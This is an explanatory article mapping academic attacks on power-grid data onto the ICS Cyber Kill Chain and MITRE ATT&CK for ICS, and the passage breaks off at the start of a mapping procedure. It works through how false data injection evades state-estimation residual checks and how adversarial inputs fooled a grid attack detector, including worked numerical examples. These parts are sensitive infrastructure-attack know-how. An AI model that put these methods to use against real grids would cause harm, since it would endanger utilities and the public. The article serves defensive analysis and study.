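# Mapping academic grid attacks onto the ICS Cyber Kill Chain and MITRE ATT&amp;CK for ICS

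## Grid control systems, their machine-learning models and the attacks studied

Operators run an electric power grid from control centres and see most of it only through data. Meters at substations measure voltages and power flows, a communications system carries the readings to the control centre, and software combines them into a picture of the grid that people and automatic programs act on. The computers, controllers and networks that do this form an industrial control system (ICS), the general name for a system that monitors and operates a physical process.

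Since 2009 academic researchers have published many papers on attackers who falsify those data. The best-known attack is false data injection (FDI), in which the attacker changes measurements so that the control centre, or a model it relies on, computes a wrong picture of the grid. More recent papers target grid machine-learning models, such as those that help to forecast demand or detect attacks. These papers usually begin with an attacker who can already read grid data and overwrite some of it. A real intruder must first gain that access, and industrial security practitioners describe the steps involved using two frameworks, the ICS Cyber Kill Chain and MITRE ATT&CK for ICS.

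### One measurement, from sensor to operator

A sensor in a substation measures, for example, the power flowing along a transmission line and passes the value to an intelligent electronic device (IED), such as the protective relay that opens a breaker when a fault occurs. A remote terminal unit (RTU), a small computer at the same site, polls the IED and sends the value by radio, telephone line, cable or satellite to the control server of the SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system. A control centre uses this system to collect measurements from remote sites and send them commands. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), published by the US standards agency NIST, describes this chain and gives an example in which the control centre polls the field devices at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds.

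The server stores the reading, a database called a historian keeps a long-term copy, and the human-machine interface (HMI), the operator's screen, displays it. Commands travel the other way along the same links. Most IEDs can act on their own programming without instructions from the centre, so a false reading in the control room does not by itself disable the relay at the substation.

Raw readings are noisy and sometimes wrong, so the control centre uses state estimation to infer the grid's voltages and flows from redundant measurements. This calculation usually runs about every 5 to 10 minutes, according to Tran, Pota and colleagues (2020) in *Designing False Data Injection Attacks Penetrating AC-based Bad Data Detection System*. The result feeds the rest of the energy management system, the control centre's main software suite. Reda, Anwar and Mahmood (2021), in *Comprehensive Survey and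 Taxonomies of False Injection Attacks in Smart Grid*, list its other parts: alarm management, automatic control of generators, the choice of which generators should run, and contingency analysis, which works out what would happen if a line or generator failed.

In a diagram from Kundur's University of Toronto lecture slides, *Cyber Security of the Smart Grid*, the control centre classes the grid as normal, in emergency or in restoration. A grid that is normal but insecure calls for preventive action, such as raising the output of a power station. A false measurement therefore does harm when a person or a program acts on the wrong estimate it produces. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) concede in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that experienced staff may notice that something looks odd during the attack they introduced.

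### The Purdue levels and the link to the business network

A utility has an IT network for its business computers and an operational (OT) network that carries measurements and commands for equipment. Engineers commonly draw these networks as a stack of six levels called the Purdue model, which dates from the early 1990s. The middle column below follows Mathezer's *The Purdue Model*, an introduction from the security training organisation SANS. The right-hand column shows where the line-flow reading fits.

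| Purdue level | Typical contents | The line-flow reading |
|---|---|---|
| 5, enterprise network | Corporate email, user directory, personnel systems | Company-wide planning |
| 4, business network | Office workstations, local file servers | Billing, reports and trends |
| IT/OT boundary | Firewalls and a buffer network | Copies pass through to the business side |
| 3, site-wide or regional supervision | Management servers, operator screens, historians | SCADA server, state estimation, operator |
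| 2, local supervision | Screens and alarms for one process | Local display at the substation |
| 1, local controllers | RTUs, programmable controllers | RTU polls the IED and forwards the value |
| 0, field devices | Sensors, actuators, IEDs | The measurement itself |

Purdue's engineers designed the model to organise the relationship between factory and office, and Mathezer stresses that they never meant it as a security design. Security practitioners still use it because it shows where barriers can go. The most important barrier is between Levels 3 and 4. People used to call it the air gap because they assumed no cable crossed it. Few modern utilities are isolated this way, because businesses want operational data for billing and planning, and remote connections save labour. In NIST's SCADA example, the corporate network connects to every control centre over a wide-area network, and staff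 can log in to field sites remotely to fix faults.

The standard remedy is a buffer network, or demilitarised zone (DMZ), where all traffic between the business and industrial networks must terminate, together with firewall rules that allow traffic only between neighbouring levels. An office computer at Level 4 should then have no direct path to Levels 2, 1 or 0. According to Mathezer, most attackers who cross from the business network into the industrial one reach Level 3 first.

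NIST warns that at Level 0, the bottom of the stack, many devices and their protocols have no means of authentication, so someone who reaches them could replay, modify or invent data. An attacker could therefore falsify the line-flow reading either at a substation, which gives access to a handful of meters behind a fence, or at the control centre, where every reading in the region passes through a few servers.

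### The residual test and how false data pass it

The mathematics of FDI is short. Write the m meter readings as a list z, and the n unknown quantities that describe the grid as a list x. In the simplified "DC" model that most of the early papers use, x holds the voltage angles at the grid's nodes, which engineers call buses. Readings and state are related by

z = Hx + e,

where H is a table of numbers with m rows and n columns, fixed by the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines, and e is measurement error. There are more meters than unknowns, so no single x fits all the readings exactly. The estimator picks the best compromise, the weighted least-squares solution

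x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz,

in which the diagonal table W gives accurate meters more weight than poor ones.

Redundancy also lets the estimator check for bad data. It uses x̂ to calculate the expected meter readings, Hx̂, and subtracts them from the actual readings, z. The difference, z − Hx̂, is the residual. If its size, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold τ, the software reports bad data. Engineers choose τ based on how many false alarms they will accept. A broken meter triggers the alarm because its reading is inconsistent with neighbouring readings, which sharply increases the residual.

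Now let an attacker add a list of changes a to the readings, so that the control centre receives z + a. Liu and colleagues asked which changes leave the residual alone, and the answer is any a of the form Hc, where c is whatever error the attacker wants in the estimate. Substituting gives

z + Hc = H(x + c) + e.

These are the readings that the meters would have sent, errors included, if the grid really had been in the state x + c. The estimator duly returns x̂ + c, and the new residual is

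(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

the same as before. If the honest readings passed the test, the false ones pass too, however large c is. The test checks whether the meters agree with one another, and here they agree about a state that does not exist.

An example with two meters and one unknown, x, shows how this works. Let H = (1, 2), so the first meter reads x and the second reads 2x, each with a typical error of 0.02. Because the meters are equally accurate, the estimate of x is (z₁ + 2z₂)/5. Suppose the true x is 1 and the meters read z₁ = 1.02 and z₂ = 1.99. A threshold of 0.05 would give roughly one false alarm in eighty checks. The attacker picks c = 0.1, which makes a = (0.1, 0.2).

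| What the attacker changes | Readings received | Estimate | Size of residual | Alarm at 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.02, 1.99 | 1.00 | 0.022 | No |
| Both meters, by 0.1 and 0.2 | 1.12, 2.19 | 1.10 | 0.022 | No |
| First meter only, by 0.1 | 1.12, 1.99 | 1.02 | 0.112 | Yes |
| Second meter only, by 0.2 | 1.02, 2.19 | 1.08 | 0.067 | Yes |

Changing both readings in step moves the estimate by 10 per cent without changing the residual. Making only one of these changes sets off the alarm. An attacker who can write to only one meter can still hide a small change in the ordinary noise. For example, raising the first reading by 0.02 gives a residual of 0.040, which passes, but moves the estimate by only 0.004. To shift the estimate by 0.1 undetected, the attacker needs to write to both meters.

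An attacker's write set is the set of measurement or command channels that the attacker can alter. The entry in the vector a for any meter outside the write set must be zero, and with too many zeros, no suitable a exists. Liu and colleagues proved that an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always find one. Far fewer are often enough, because each meter's reading on a real grid depends on only a few state variables. In their simulations on the IEEE 300-bus system, a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker needed 10 meters in most cases to introduce a chosen error into one state variable.

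The figure of ten out of 1,122 meters leaves out the effort of reaching them, though papers often cite results of this sort as a measure of how exposed grids are. The same article calls it "nontrivial" to manipulate meters inside protected substations, and equally hard to learn H, which changes with every maintenance job and equipment outage and normally exists only inside control centres.

The simplified model also affects whether these attacks succeed. Industrial estimators mostly use the full "AC" equations, in which a nonlinear function h(x) replaces the linear Hx. Tran and colleagues generated 100 random attacks of the form Hc on a nine-bus grid and fed them to a commercial AC estimator. The calculation failed to converge in 46 cases. It converged in the other 54, but none of those attacks fully passed the bad-data check.

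AC estimation does not prevent these attacks, however. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected method, which is to choose a false state x′ and add a = h(x′) − h(x) to the readings. This again leaves the residual unchanged. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for false readings that remain consistent with the AC power-flow equations. The method requires knowledge of the present state x as well as the grid's equations, and someone has to collect that information from inside the system and keep it current.

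### Where grids use machine learning

State estimation is a fixed calculation from known physics. Utilities and researchers have also added models that learn from past data, and the evidence for their use is much stronger for some functions than for others.

Forecasting is the clearest case, because a grid operator must match generation to demand from moment to moment and so needs predictions of load and of wind and solar output. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90 per cent of the state's electric load. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) separates the tools ERCOT already has from those it might adopt, and lists two in the first group. One forecasts the charge held in grid batteries and the demand of large flexible loads, and the other looks for anomalies behind price spikes in the electricity market. Such forecasting models draw on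 historical data, weather, consumer behaviour and measurements from the grid. Some of these inputs, especially weather, normally come from outside the OT network, so an attacker might corrupt a forecast without entering that network.

Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) report in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, published by Idaho National Laboratory, that grid operators already use AI to monitor transmission lines, isolate faults and predict swings in supply and demand. Large utilities may build their own models, while smaller ones tend to buy products that contain them. Some models come embedded in devices such as smart meters. A purchased tool that runs in a supplier's cloud has no obvious place on the Purdue diagram, and it means someone could also tamper with data at the supplier.

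By October 2026 the trade press was reporting that utilities were already using AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, also finds that uneven or unauditable outputs hold back wider use, and quotes an expert who thinks most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read. After an incident, such a utility would struggle to find out whether someone had altered a model's inputs. Much of the other news is about plans. DiGangi (2026), in *Santee Cooper partners with Google in shift toward AI-driven forecasting*, reports a state-owned utility's plans for weather, load and financial forecasting. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, describes US Department of Energy funding for tools that would support operators in real time.

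Many research papers study attack detection, but there is much less evidence that control centres depend on learned detectors. Xiao and Weng say current practice relies mainly on residual tests, and the anomaly detector on ERCOT's list monitors market prices. The research models use measurements, network traffic or both as inputs. Hoque and colleagues' detector uses 34 quantities for each half-second of operation. Of these, 22 are physical, such as average voltage, current and frequency, and 12 describe traffic, such as the number of data packets and the number of distinct network addresses.

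A detector's inputs limit which attacks it can catch. On recorded substation traffic, a detector that used only network features caught 87 to 98 per cent of attacks that disturbed the structure of the traffic, but only 11 to 35 per cent of those that changed the values inside otherwise normal messages, as FDI does.

Stability assessment determines whether the grid would settle after a sudden disturbance, such as the loss of a large generator. Engineers do this by simulation, which is slow, so researchers train models to predict the result immediately from a snapshot of voltages, flows and generator outputs. Those inputs come from state estimation or from fast synchronised sensors. ERCOT's list of current tools contains no such model, so attacks on these models mostly target, for now, something utilities might install later.

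### Adversarial examples in the same notation

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually by a small amount, so that a learned model gives a wrong output. In the notation above, the model receives readings z and computes f(z), which might be a forecast, a stability verdict or the probability of an attack. The attacker looks for a change a that makes f(z + a) wrong. Researchers normally cap the size of a, and careful ones also set a to zero wherever the attacker has no write access.

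In the two-meter example, a learned model might warn of an overload whenever 0.3z₁ + 0.4z₂ exceeds 1.10. The unaltered readings give a score of 1.102, which triggers the warning. Lowering the second reading by 0.01 reduces the score to 1.098 and removes the warning, while the residual rises only from 0.022 to 0.027, still well under the threshold. Altering one meter is enough this time because the readings are close to the model's decision boundary and the attacker wants to change the model's output without moving the state estimate very far. Real models have many more inputs and irregular boundaries, but the write set an attack needs still depends on which calculation it targets.

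The attacker also needs information to find an effective a. In FDI, the attacker solves an equation, which requires H. Against a learned model, the attacker searches for a, either by sending trial inputs to the model and observing its outputs or by training a substitute that behaves like it. Querying a detector inside a control centre requires access separate from the ability to change a meter's readings.

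An attacker can combine the two attacks by searching only among changes of the form Hc. Hoque and colleagues did this on a simulated 14-bus grid. They trained a detector on 1,200 normal and 1,200 attacked snapshots, then ran an automated search for the c that the detector classified as harmless with the highest confidence. The detector's macro-F1 score fell from 0.97 to 0.33. This score is an average over the classes that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and it equals 1 for a perfect detector.

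In a harder variant, where some lines had no meters, the search reduced detection to only 26 per cent of the injected cases. Retraining the detector on examples of such attacks raised it to 53 per cent. All of these false readings satisfied the DC model's physics by construction, so they would also have passed a DC estimator's residual test.

The paper also includes a cruder experiment, in which the attacker edits the detector's 34 input quantities directly. Macro-F1 dropped to 0.67 when the attacker could change the physical quantities, and to 0.34 when the attacker could also change the traffic quantities. The researchers present these figures as stress tests and say that such edits are not feasible on a grid. A person who falsifies a meter cannot freely set the number of packets on the network in the same half-second. Other papers report attacks on model inputs without that warning, so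 readers have to work out what an attacker would need to control.

Even the physically consistent attacks start from the list a, which is the same whether the attacker visited ten substations or changed ten values on one server, although the work involved and the chances of discovery are very different. Tran and colleagues suggest that a compromised operator's computer or account could supply the access they assume, but this leaves open how the attacker compromised it. A score of 0.33 therefore describes what happens once the attacker is in place. How the attacker got there may change what a utility should conclude from the score.

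## The ICS Cyber Kill Chain and ATT&amp;CK for ICS

The ICS Cyber Kill Chain treats an attack as a campaign, a series of steps from an intruder's first research on a target to a physical effect on its equipment. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) introduced the model so that a defender who finds an intruder can judge how far the campaign has progressed. The model adapts the Cyber Kill Chain, which analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011 and which defenders of business networks had since widely adopted.

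The main addition in the ICS Cyber Kill Chain is a second stage. In Stage 1 attackers break into the network, and in Stage 2 they develop and carry out an attack on the physical process. An intruder who can copy files out of a business network has often achieved the goal, but in an industrial system the same intruder has only reached the point where work on the process can begin. To affect the process predictably, the attacker needs to know in detail how its engineers designed it, including its safety systems.

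### Stage 1: getting in and learning the system

Stage 1 begins with planning, which is mostly research. Company announcements, social media profiles and search engines that index internet-connected devices help an attacker find people, accounts and equipment worth pursuing. An attacker targeting a utility also reads about its industrial process and where that process might be vulnerable. Much of this research happens on the public internet, where the utility cannot observe it.

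Preparation comes next and can involve weaponisation, targeting or both. An attacker might weaponise an ordinary document, for example, by hiding malicious code in it. Targeting means choosing the victims and the method to use against them. An attacker who already has a working login for the utility's remote-access service does not need a weaponised document.

In the intrusion phase, the attacker delivers the document or uses the login, exploits the weakness that makes it work, and then installs software or modifies what is already there. Assante and Lee count any attempt as an intrusion, successful or not. They include modification because the tools built into Windows are often enough for an intruder, and a defender who looks only for malware would miss their use.

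In the management and enablement phase, the attacker sets up command and control, a channel for sending instructions in and getting data out. Capable attackers usually set up several channels in case defenders find one. A channel does not have to be fast or even two-way, and getting instructions into a well-protected network may take a long time.

Assante and Lee call the last phase sustainment, entrenchment, development and execution. In this phase, the attacker uses the access to find more systems, move between them, capture passwords, copy data out and remove traces. Work on the process attack itself comes later, despite the word "development" in the name.

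For an attack on grid data, this phase supplies the knowledge needed for the calculations. Liu and colleagues expected the table H to stay inside control centres, but Assante and Lee warn that a significant amount of engineering information sits on corporate networks, where protection is weaker, and that suppliers and partner companies may hold more. They do not discuss state estimation, so it remains unclear whether an office computer would hold a usable copy of H. Still, an attacker might collect part of the necessary knowledge before crossing into the OT network.

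Stage 1 is complete once the attacker has compromised the security of the control system and can move on to Stage 2. Some attackers can skip Stage 1, for example because a utility has connected control equipment directly to the internet or because they already have the information they need from another company's network.

Attackers can also cause harm by accident during Stage 1. Industrial equipment is sensitive, so scanning a control network to see what is on it may interrupt communications or make a device fail. Assante and Lee keep such accidents in Stage 1 because the attacker did not intend them. They are a serious risk for a government's hackers, because the targeted country may mistake an accident for a deliberate attack.

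### Stage 2: building, testing and carrying out the attack

Stage 2 starts with development, in which the attacker builds a capability for one particular installation and one intended effect, working mainly from data copied out during Stage 1. Assante and Lee therefore expect development to happen on computers elsewhere, out of the defender's sight. They think only a brazen attacker with a very low opinion of the staff would experiment on the live system instead. Development can take a long time, so the utility may see an intrusion, then a long quiet period, then an attack.

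The attacker then tests the attack on equipment similar or identical to the target's. Even a crude attack that floods a system with traffic needs some testing. For a larger effect, the attacker may have to buy the same controllers and software that the utility uses. Assante and Lee see one chance of detection at this stage, because government agencies with the right sources might notice unusual purchases of industrial equipment.

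The same applies to false grid data. None of the attacks that Tran and colleagues designed for the simplified DC model got fully past a commercial state estimator, and an attacker who skipped testing would have learned this only during an attack on a live control room.

The final phase, the attack itself, has three steps. The attacker delivers the capability to the target system, installs it or modifies what the system already does, and executes it. An attack may have several parts that run in sequence or at the same time. Some create the conditions for the main effect, some start it, and others support it while it unfolds.

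Assante and Lee's example of a supporting part of an attack is false state information that convinces operators all is well. Many of the academic papers treat false data as the whole attack, but in the kill chain it can also conceal something else, such as a change to the equipment. A paper that evaluates only the false readings may therefore cover one component of an attack, and the rest would need to be developed elsewhere.

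### The scale of difficulty

The difficulty of Stage 2 depends on the system's security, the process, its safety design and the effect the attacker wants. Assante and Lee rank the possible effects by difficulty. Simple disruption, such as stopping a control system from communicating, is at the easy end. Manipulating the process in a way the attacker has designed is much harder, and so is keeping the ability to attack again.

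"The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain" also sorts attackers' objectives into loss, denial and manipulation. An operator can lose the view of the process, be temporarily denied it, or be shown a false one, and the same three things can happen to control. Separate entries cover triggering, blocking or manipulating the safety systems, and manipulating sensors and instruments.

False data injection belongs with manipulation of view and of sensors, which are among the objectives that demand detailed knowledge. The arithmetic in the previous section's two-meter example took only a few lines, but the scale rates the work of making an effect happen reliably in a particular plant. A paper can show that an attack vector is easy to compute without measuring that work. Assante and Lee offer the scale as expert judgement and attach no costs or durations to it, so it can be used to rank attacks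 but not to measure how much harder one is than another.

### Havex and Stuxnet

Assante and Lee apply the model to two campaigns, Havex and Stuxnet. Havex was a remote-access program first used for general espionage. Its operators adapted it to gather information about industrial systems at thousands of sites over at least three years. Stuxnet was malware that reportedly destroyed uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran.

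| Phase | Havex | Stuxnet |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Research on target companies and their suppliers | Research on Natanz, perhaps partly on the ground |
| Preparation | Malicious email attachments, infected supplier websites, altered software installers | Malware on a laptop or removable drive |
| Intrusion | Staff opened the attachment, visited the site or ran the installer | Someone brought the device inside, knowingly or not |
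| Management and enablement | Contact with the attackers' servers | Contact once the malware reached a machine with internet access |
| Sustainment to execution | Scans for industrial equipment, data copied out | Data on the plant gathered over years |
| Stage 2: develop and test | None documented | An updated version for the plant's equipment |
| Stage 2: deliver and install | None documented | Spread of the update, including to machines with the older version |
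| Stage 2: execute | None documented | Manipulation of the process until centrifuges destroyed themselves |

Havex spread in three ways, which reached different depths of a company's network. The emails mostly affected business networks and revealed little about control systems, unless a company kept engineering files there. Infected supplier websites mostly affected the buffer network. The altered installers went deepest because engineers downloaded them and carried them into the control network, which exposed even companies with well-separated networks. Most infections reported for this route were at the supervisory level, which includes operator screens and engineering workstations.

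Assante and Lee call Havex a generally successful Stage 1 attack, since by October 2015 nobody had documented any later activity by the group. Their own account of development makes this lack of evidence hard to interpret, because defenders would have seen nothing more whether the attackers had stopped or were using the stolen data to build something in a laboratory.

Stuxnet went through both stages of the kill chain and touched every level of the Purdue model. Its first version may have only collected information and contained nothing aimed at industrial equipment. The later version acted only when it found a certain kind of Siemens server connected to specific controllers in a specific state. The attackers could define these conditions because they had studied the plant closely.

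The Stuxnet mapping relies on a good deal of reconstruction. Assante and Lee write that the attackers "may have" researched routes into the facility, and that the most common theory is delivery by laptop or USB drive. They date the earliest estimates of the campaign to 2006 and 2007, while a change log from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research programme at MITRE, gives November 2008 for the earliest use of any component. Assante and Lee acknowledge that industrial companies rarely have good forensic evidence and say that a high-level account is enough for their purpose. Such an account can illustrate the model, but two cases, only one of which reached the end of the kill chain, cannot establish that successful attackers usually follow these steps.

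### ATT&CK for ICS and its twelve tactics

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATT&CK, a knowledge base of what attackers have done, based on public reports and observation. The first version covered Windows computers in businesses and grew into ATT&CK for Enterprise, which covers IT systems generally. MITRE (2020) released ATT&CK for ICS on 7 January 2020, after more than 100 people from 39 organisations had reviewed or contributed to it. It cited the attacks that cut power in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016 among its reasons.

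In ATT&CK, a tactic is the attacker's immediate goal, and a technique is a way to reach it. A matrix shows each tactic as a column with its techniques underneath. The ICS matrix has 12 tactics, which the table lists in MITRE's order, each with an example technique from version 19.

| Tactic | The attacker's goal | Example of a technique |
|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | Get into the industrial environment | External Remote Services |
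| Execution | Run code, or change functions and data without permission | Command-Line Interface |
| Persistence | Keep a foothold | Insecure Credentials |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher-level permissions | Exploitation for Privilege Escalation |
| Evasion | Avoid security defences | Masquerading |
| Discovery | Locate and assess targets | Network Connection Enumeration |
| Lateral Movement | Move through the environment | Lateral Tool Transfer |
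| Collection | Gather data and knowledge of the process | Data from Information Repositories |
| Command and Control | Communicate with compromised systems | Connection Proxy |
| Inhibit Response Function | Stop safety, protection or operators from responding | Alarm Suppression |
| Impair Process Control | Manipulate, disable or damage physical control | Brute Force I/O |
| Impact | Manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems, data and surroundings | Manipulation of View |

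The tactics Inhibit Response Function and Impair Process Control exist because the equipment is physical. A grid protection system acts only when there is a fault, so an attacker can disable it without any immediate sign of trouble. *Inhibit Response Function (TA0107)*, a page from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, distinguishes this tactic from Evasion, in which an attacker tries to go unnoticed. An attacker who inhibits a response may actively prevent staff or machines from dealing with a danger they already know about.

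According to the security company Tripwire, MITRE built the ATT&CK for ICS matrix from the 12 tactics then in Enterprise, dropping Privilege Escalation, Credential Access and Exfiltration and adding the two industrial tactics, for a total of 11. The launch version had 81 techniques, according to Security Affairs' *MITRE presents ATT&CK for ICS, a knowledge base for ICS*. MITRE has since restored Privilege Escalation.

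Version 20 of ATT&CK, which MITRE's *Updates* (2026) dates to 13 October 2026, has 78 techniques and 26 sub-techniques (narrower variants of a technique) for ICS. It also lists 10 ICS campaigns, including newly added attacks on US water utilities. Enterprise has 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques and 57 campaigns. The ICS catalogue is smaller partly because MITRE aims to include only techniques that someone has observed, and there are far fewer public cases of industrial attacks.

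### What a technique entry contains

Unauthorized Message: Reporting Message is the most relevant entry for false data. A reporting message carries measurements or equipment status, such as the line-flow reading in the previous section. MITRE's *Unauthorized Message* (2026) explains that an attacker can falsely report normal conditions to hide something, or report a made-up fault to distract staff from the real problem.

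Every entry has an identifier, here T1692.002, a version number, and the dates it was created and last changed. Procedure examples, which are real cases in which someone used the technique, follow the description. This entry has only one, the Maroochy water breach in Australia. A former employee of the company that had installed a sewage system's radio controls used a radio to send false data and instructions to the system's pumping stations and central computer. The entry has no example from a power grid, although researchers have published a lot of mathematical work on the technique's use against grids.

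The entry lists nine types of targeted asset, including control servers, operator screens, RTUs, IEDs and safety controllers, so it covers false readings at any point from the substation to the control centre. The suggested mitigations are to authenticate messages, filter traffic, restrict which machines may connect and separate parts of the network. They all aim to stop an unauthorised sender. Unlike the residual test, none of them checks whether a measurement is physically plausible.

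The last main part explains how defenders might detect the technique, and in this entry it gives four analytics, or detection rules. Two look for an unrecognised program on a Windows or Linux computer that creates measurements or overwrites stored ones. The third looks for messages whose network address does not match their stated source device. The fourth compares a device's reading with an independent measurement and checks the device's hardware address.

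A defender therefore needs to know where the false values enter. A paper that specifies only a, the list of changes, does not give enough information to choose among the four rules.

### Entries for data attacks, and the change in version 19

Unauthorized Message: Reporting Message describes sending false data. Other entries describe how the attacker gets into position, what the attacker learns and what the attack causes.

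| What happens | ATT&CK for ICS entry | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker sends false measurements | Unauthorized Message: Reporting Message | Evasion, Impair Process Control |
| The attacker sends false commands | Unauthorized Message: Command Message | Evasion, Impair Process Control |
| The attacker intercepts traffic and can alter it on the way | Adversary-in-the-Middle | Collection |
| The attacker stops measurements from arriving | Block Operational Technology Message: Reporting Message | Inhibit Response Function |
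| The attacker reads diagrams and specifications | Data from Information Repositories | Collection |
| Operators or controllers receive a false picture | Manipulation of View | Impact |
| The attacker manipulates physical control | Manipulation of Control | Impact |

A false data injection attack will usually match at least two entries in ATT&CK for ICS, one for the false measurement and one for the false view it produces. MITRE defines Manipulation of View as an attempt to change the information that reaches operators or controllers, while the process itself may be in a very different state from the one reported. This definition fits an attack on a state estimator well. However, no entry distinguishes a change that passes the residual test from one that sets off the alarm at once, because the catalogue leaves out the physics.

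Older papers use different names for some of these entries. Until April 2026, the entry for false measurements was called Spoof Reporting Message. Version 19 replaced it with Unauthorized Message: Reporting Message, as part of the first set of industrial sub-techniques. MITRE's *April 2026 ICS Updates* (2026), a data file that accompanied the release, places the new entry under both Evasion and Impair Process Control.

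The change had been coming for some time. Industrial Cyber's *MITRE unveils ATT&CK v15 with upgraded detections, analytic format, cross-domain adversary insights* reported that MITRE planned sub-techniques for version 16, together with a guide for converting old entries to new ones. They arrived three versions later. The April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) names the replacement for each of nine withdrawn techniques, and four of those concern messages:

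| Entry before version 19 | Entry from version 19 |
|---|---|
| Spoof Reporting Message | Unauthorized Message: Reporting Message |
| Unauthorized Command Message | Unauthorized Message: Command Message |
| Block Reporting Message | Block Operational Technology Message: Reporting Message |
| Block Command Message | Block Operational Technology Message: Command Message |

Converting the names is easy, but totals need care. An older mapping that included both false measurements and false commands listed two techniques, but under version 19 it lists two sub-techniques of a single technique. Someone comparing old and new counts of covered techniques could see a decline in coverage when only the catalogue has changed. A mapping should therefore state which version it uses.

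### Campaign against behaviour

The ICS Cyber Kill Chain describes one attacker's actions against one target over time, while ATT&CK for ICS breaks many attacks into separate behaviours and groups them by purpose.

| | ICS Cyber Kill Chain | ATT&CK for ICS |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | A whole campaign | Individual behaviours from many attacks |
| Order | Steps follow one another, and Stage 2 builds on Stage 1 | No fixed order |
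| Level of detail | 13 steps in two stages | 78 techniques and 26 sub-techniques in version 20 |
| Revision | One paper from 2015 | Regular releases, two of them major in 2026 |
| Research before entry | Planning phase | No tactic |
| Building and testing the attack | Develop and test steps | No tactic |
| Stealing credentials | One activity in the last phase of Stage 1 | No tactic |
| Physical result | Loss, denial or manipulation of view, control and safety | Impact tactic |

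A blank in the mapping is easier to interpret in the kill chain, where the stages follow a set order, than in ATT&CK. If a paper demonstrates the execution of an attack but doesn't describe its delivery, the blank under delivery marks an assumption, because execution comes after delivery. A blank under Privilege Escalation in the ATT&CK matrix is harder to interpret. The paper may have left that step out, or the attacker may never have needed higher permissions. The matrix's columns run roughly from entry to damage, but an attacker can repeat a tactic, skip it or return to it later.

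ATT&CK describes the attacker's actions more precisely than the kill chain does. The kill chain's "act" step covers everything from reading a diagram to capturing a password, while ATT&CK has separate entries for many of these behaviours, each with affected assets and ways to detect it. The kill chain offers very few distinctions for comparing two papers whose attacks both begin inside the OT network.

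### Where tool development appears

The three rows marked "no tactic" could mislead someone who mapped papers onto the industrial matrix alone. For example, a paper may assume that the attacker already has a working copy of a utility's attack detector and uses it to find false readings that the detector will miss. Building and testing that copy belongs to the develop and test steps of Stage 2 in the kill chain, so a kill chain mapping would show that the paper omits this work. A mapping onto the industrial matrix would not show the omission, because the matrix has no column for the work.

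The same omission can hide what a paper contributes. Liu and colleagues' derivation and simulations resemble development and testing more than intrusion. ATT&CK for ICS would cover only the false messages their paper assumes and the false picture of the grid those messages create.

MITRE's Enterprise matrix covers building or acquiring tools under its Resource Development tactic. In version 8, released in October 2020, MITRE added this tactic and Reconnaissance to Enterprise to hold material from PRE-ATT&CK, a separate matrix for work that attackers do before entering a network. *The MITRE matrix*, by Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), relates PRE-ATT&CK to the first two phases of Lockheed Martin's kill chain. Enterprise also has a Credential Access tactic for stealing passwords and other logins. The industrial matrix instead lists Insecure Credentials under Persistence and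 Lateral Movement, which concern what an attacker does with a weak login.

Resource Development in the Enterprise matrix does not exactly match the kill chain's develop step. Assante and Lee put a malicious email attachment in the preparation phase of Stage 1 and an attack designed for one plant's equipment in Stage 2. Resource Development would cover both. A mapping that uses only ATT&CK will therefore show that an attacker built something, but may not show whether it was an ordinary intrusion tool or the product of months of engineering aimed at a particular grid.

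### MITRE's combined matrix

MITRE designed ATT&CK for ICS to cover only part of an attack. *In Pursuit of a Gestalt Visualization* (Kapellmann Zafra, Lunden et al., 2020), a joint article by MITRE and the security company Mandiant, explains that the matrix begins where ATT&CK for Enterprise ends. *Threat-based Security Controls to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (2025) places the matrix's focus at Levels 0 to 2 of the Purdue model, from field devices to local supervision.

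State estimation runs at Level 3, where the boundary between the two matrices is awkward. The servers and workstations there often run Windows or Linux, but they also run the software that controls the grid. Kapellmann Zafra and colleagues call them intermediary systems and say that attackers often use them to reach the industrial equipment. ATT&CK for ICS covers the industrial software on these machines, while Enterprise covers the operating system underneath. Mapping an attack that took over a SCADA server through Windows and then falsified readings would therefore require entries from both matrices.

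The article's solution is a single matrix that places the industrial tactics and techniques among the Enterprise ones and merges those that overlap. The matrix keeps separate Impact columns for Enterprise and industrial systems because damage to a computer differs from damage to an industrial operation, and one can cause the other. For example, if an attacker encrypts the files on an operator's workstation, the operator may be unable to monitor the process. A December 2020 revision accounted for the tactics MITRE had just added to Enterprise.

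Kapellmann Zafra and colleagues also considered including only the Enterprise techniques that could affect intermediary systems. They found that this would save little effort, since 176 of the 184 Enterprise techniques at the time applied to Windows. The combined matrix is therefore large. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Threat Collection* offers a downloadable version with 251 techniques and 441 sub-techniques. The center's researchers chose them by considering 21 types of asset in a typical mix of business and industrial systems.

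Few of those entries will apply to any one academic paper, so a mapper would learn very little from the share of all 692 that a paper covers. The combined matrix is useful for its additional columns, which include Reconnaissance, Resource Development and Credential Access. If a paper begins with a stolen login and a finished attack tool, blanks in these columns show that it doesn't cover how the attacker got either one. The same paper could appear to have left out much less on the industrial matrix alone, which lacks these columns.

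## How to map an attack paper

Mapping an attack paper means going through its threat model and experiments and recording, for each stage of the attack, whether the researchers carried it out or took it for granted. The procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the version of the framework.
2. Choose the unit, which is one attack and not one paper.
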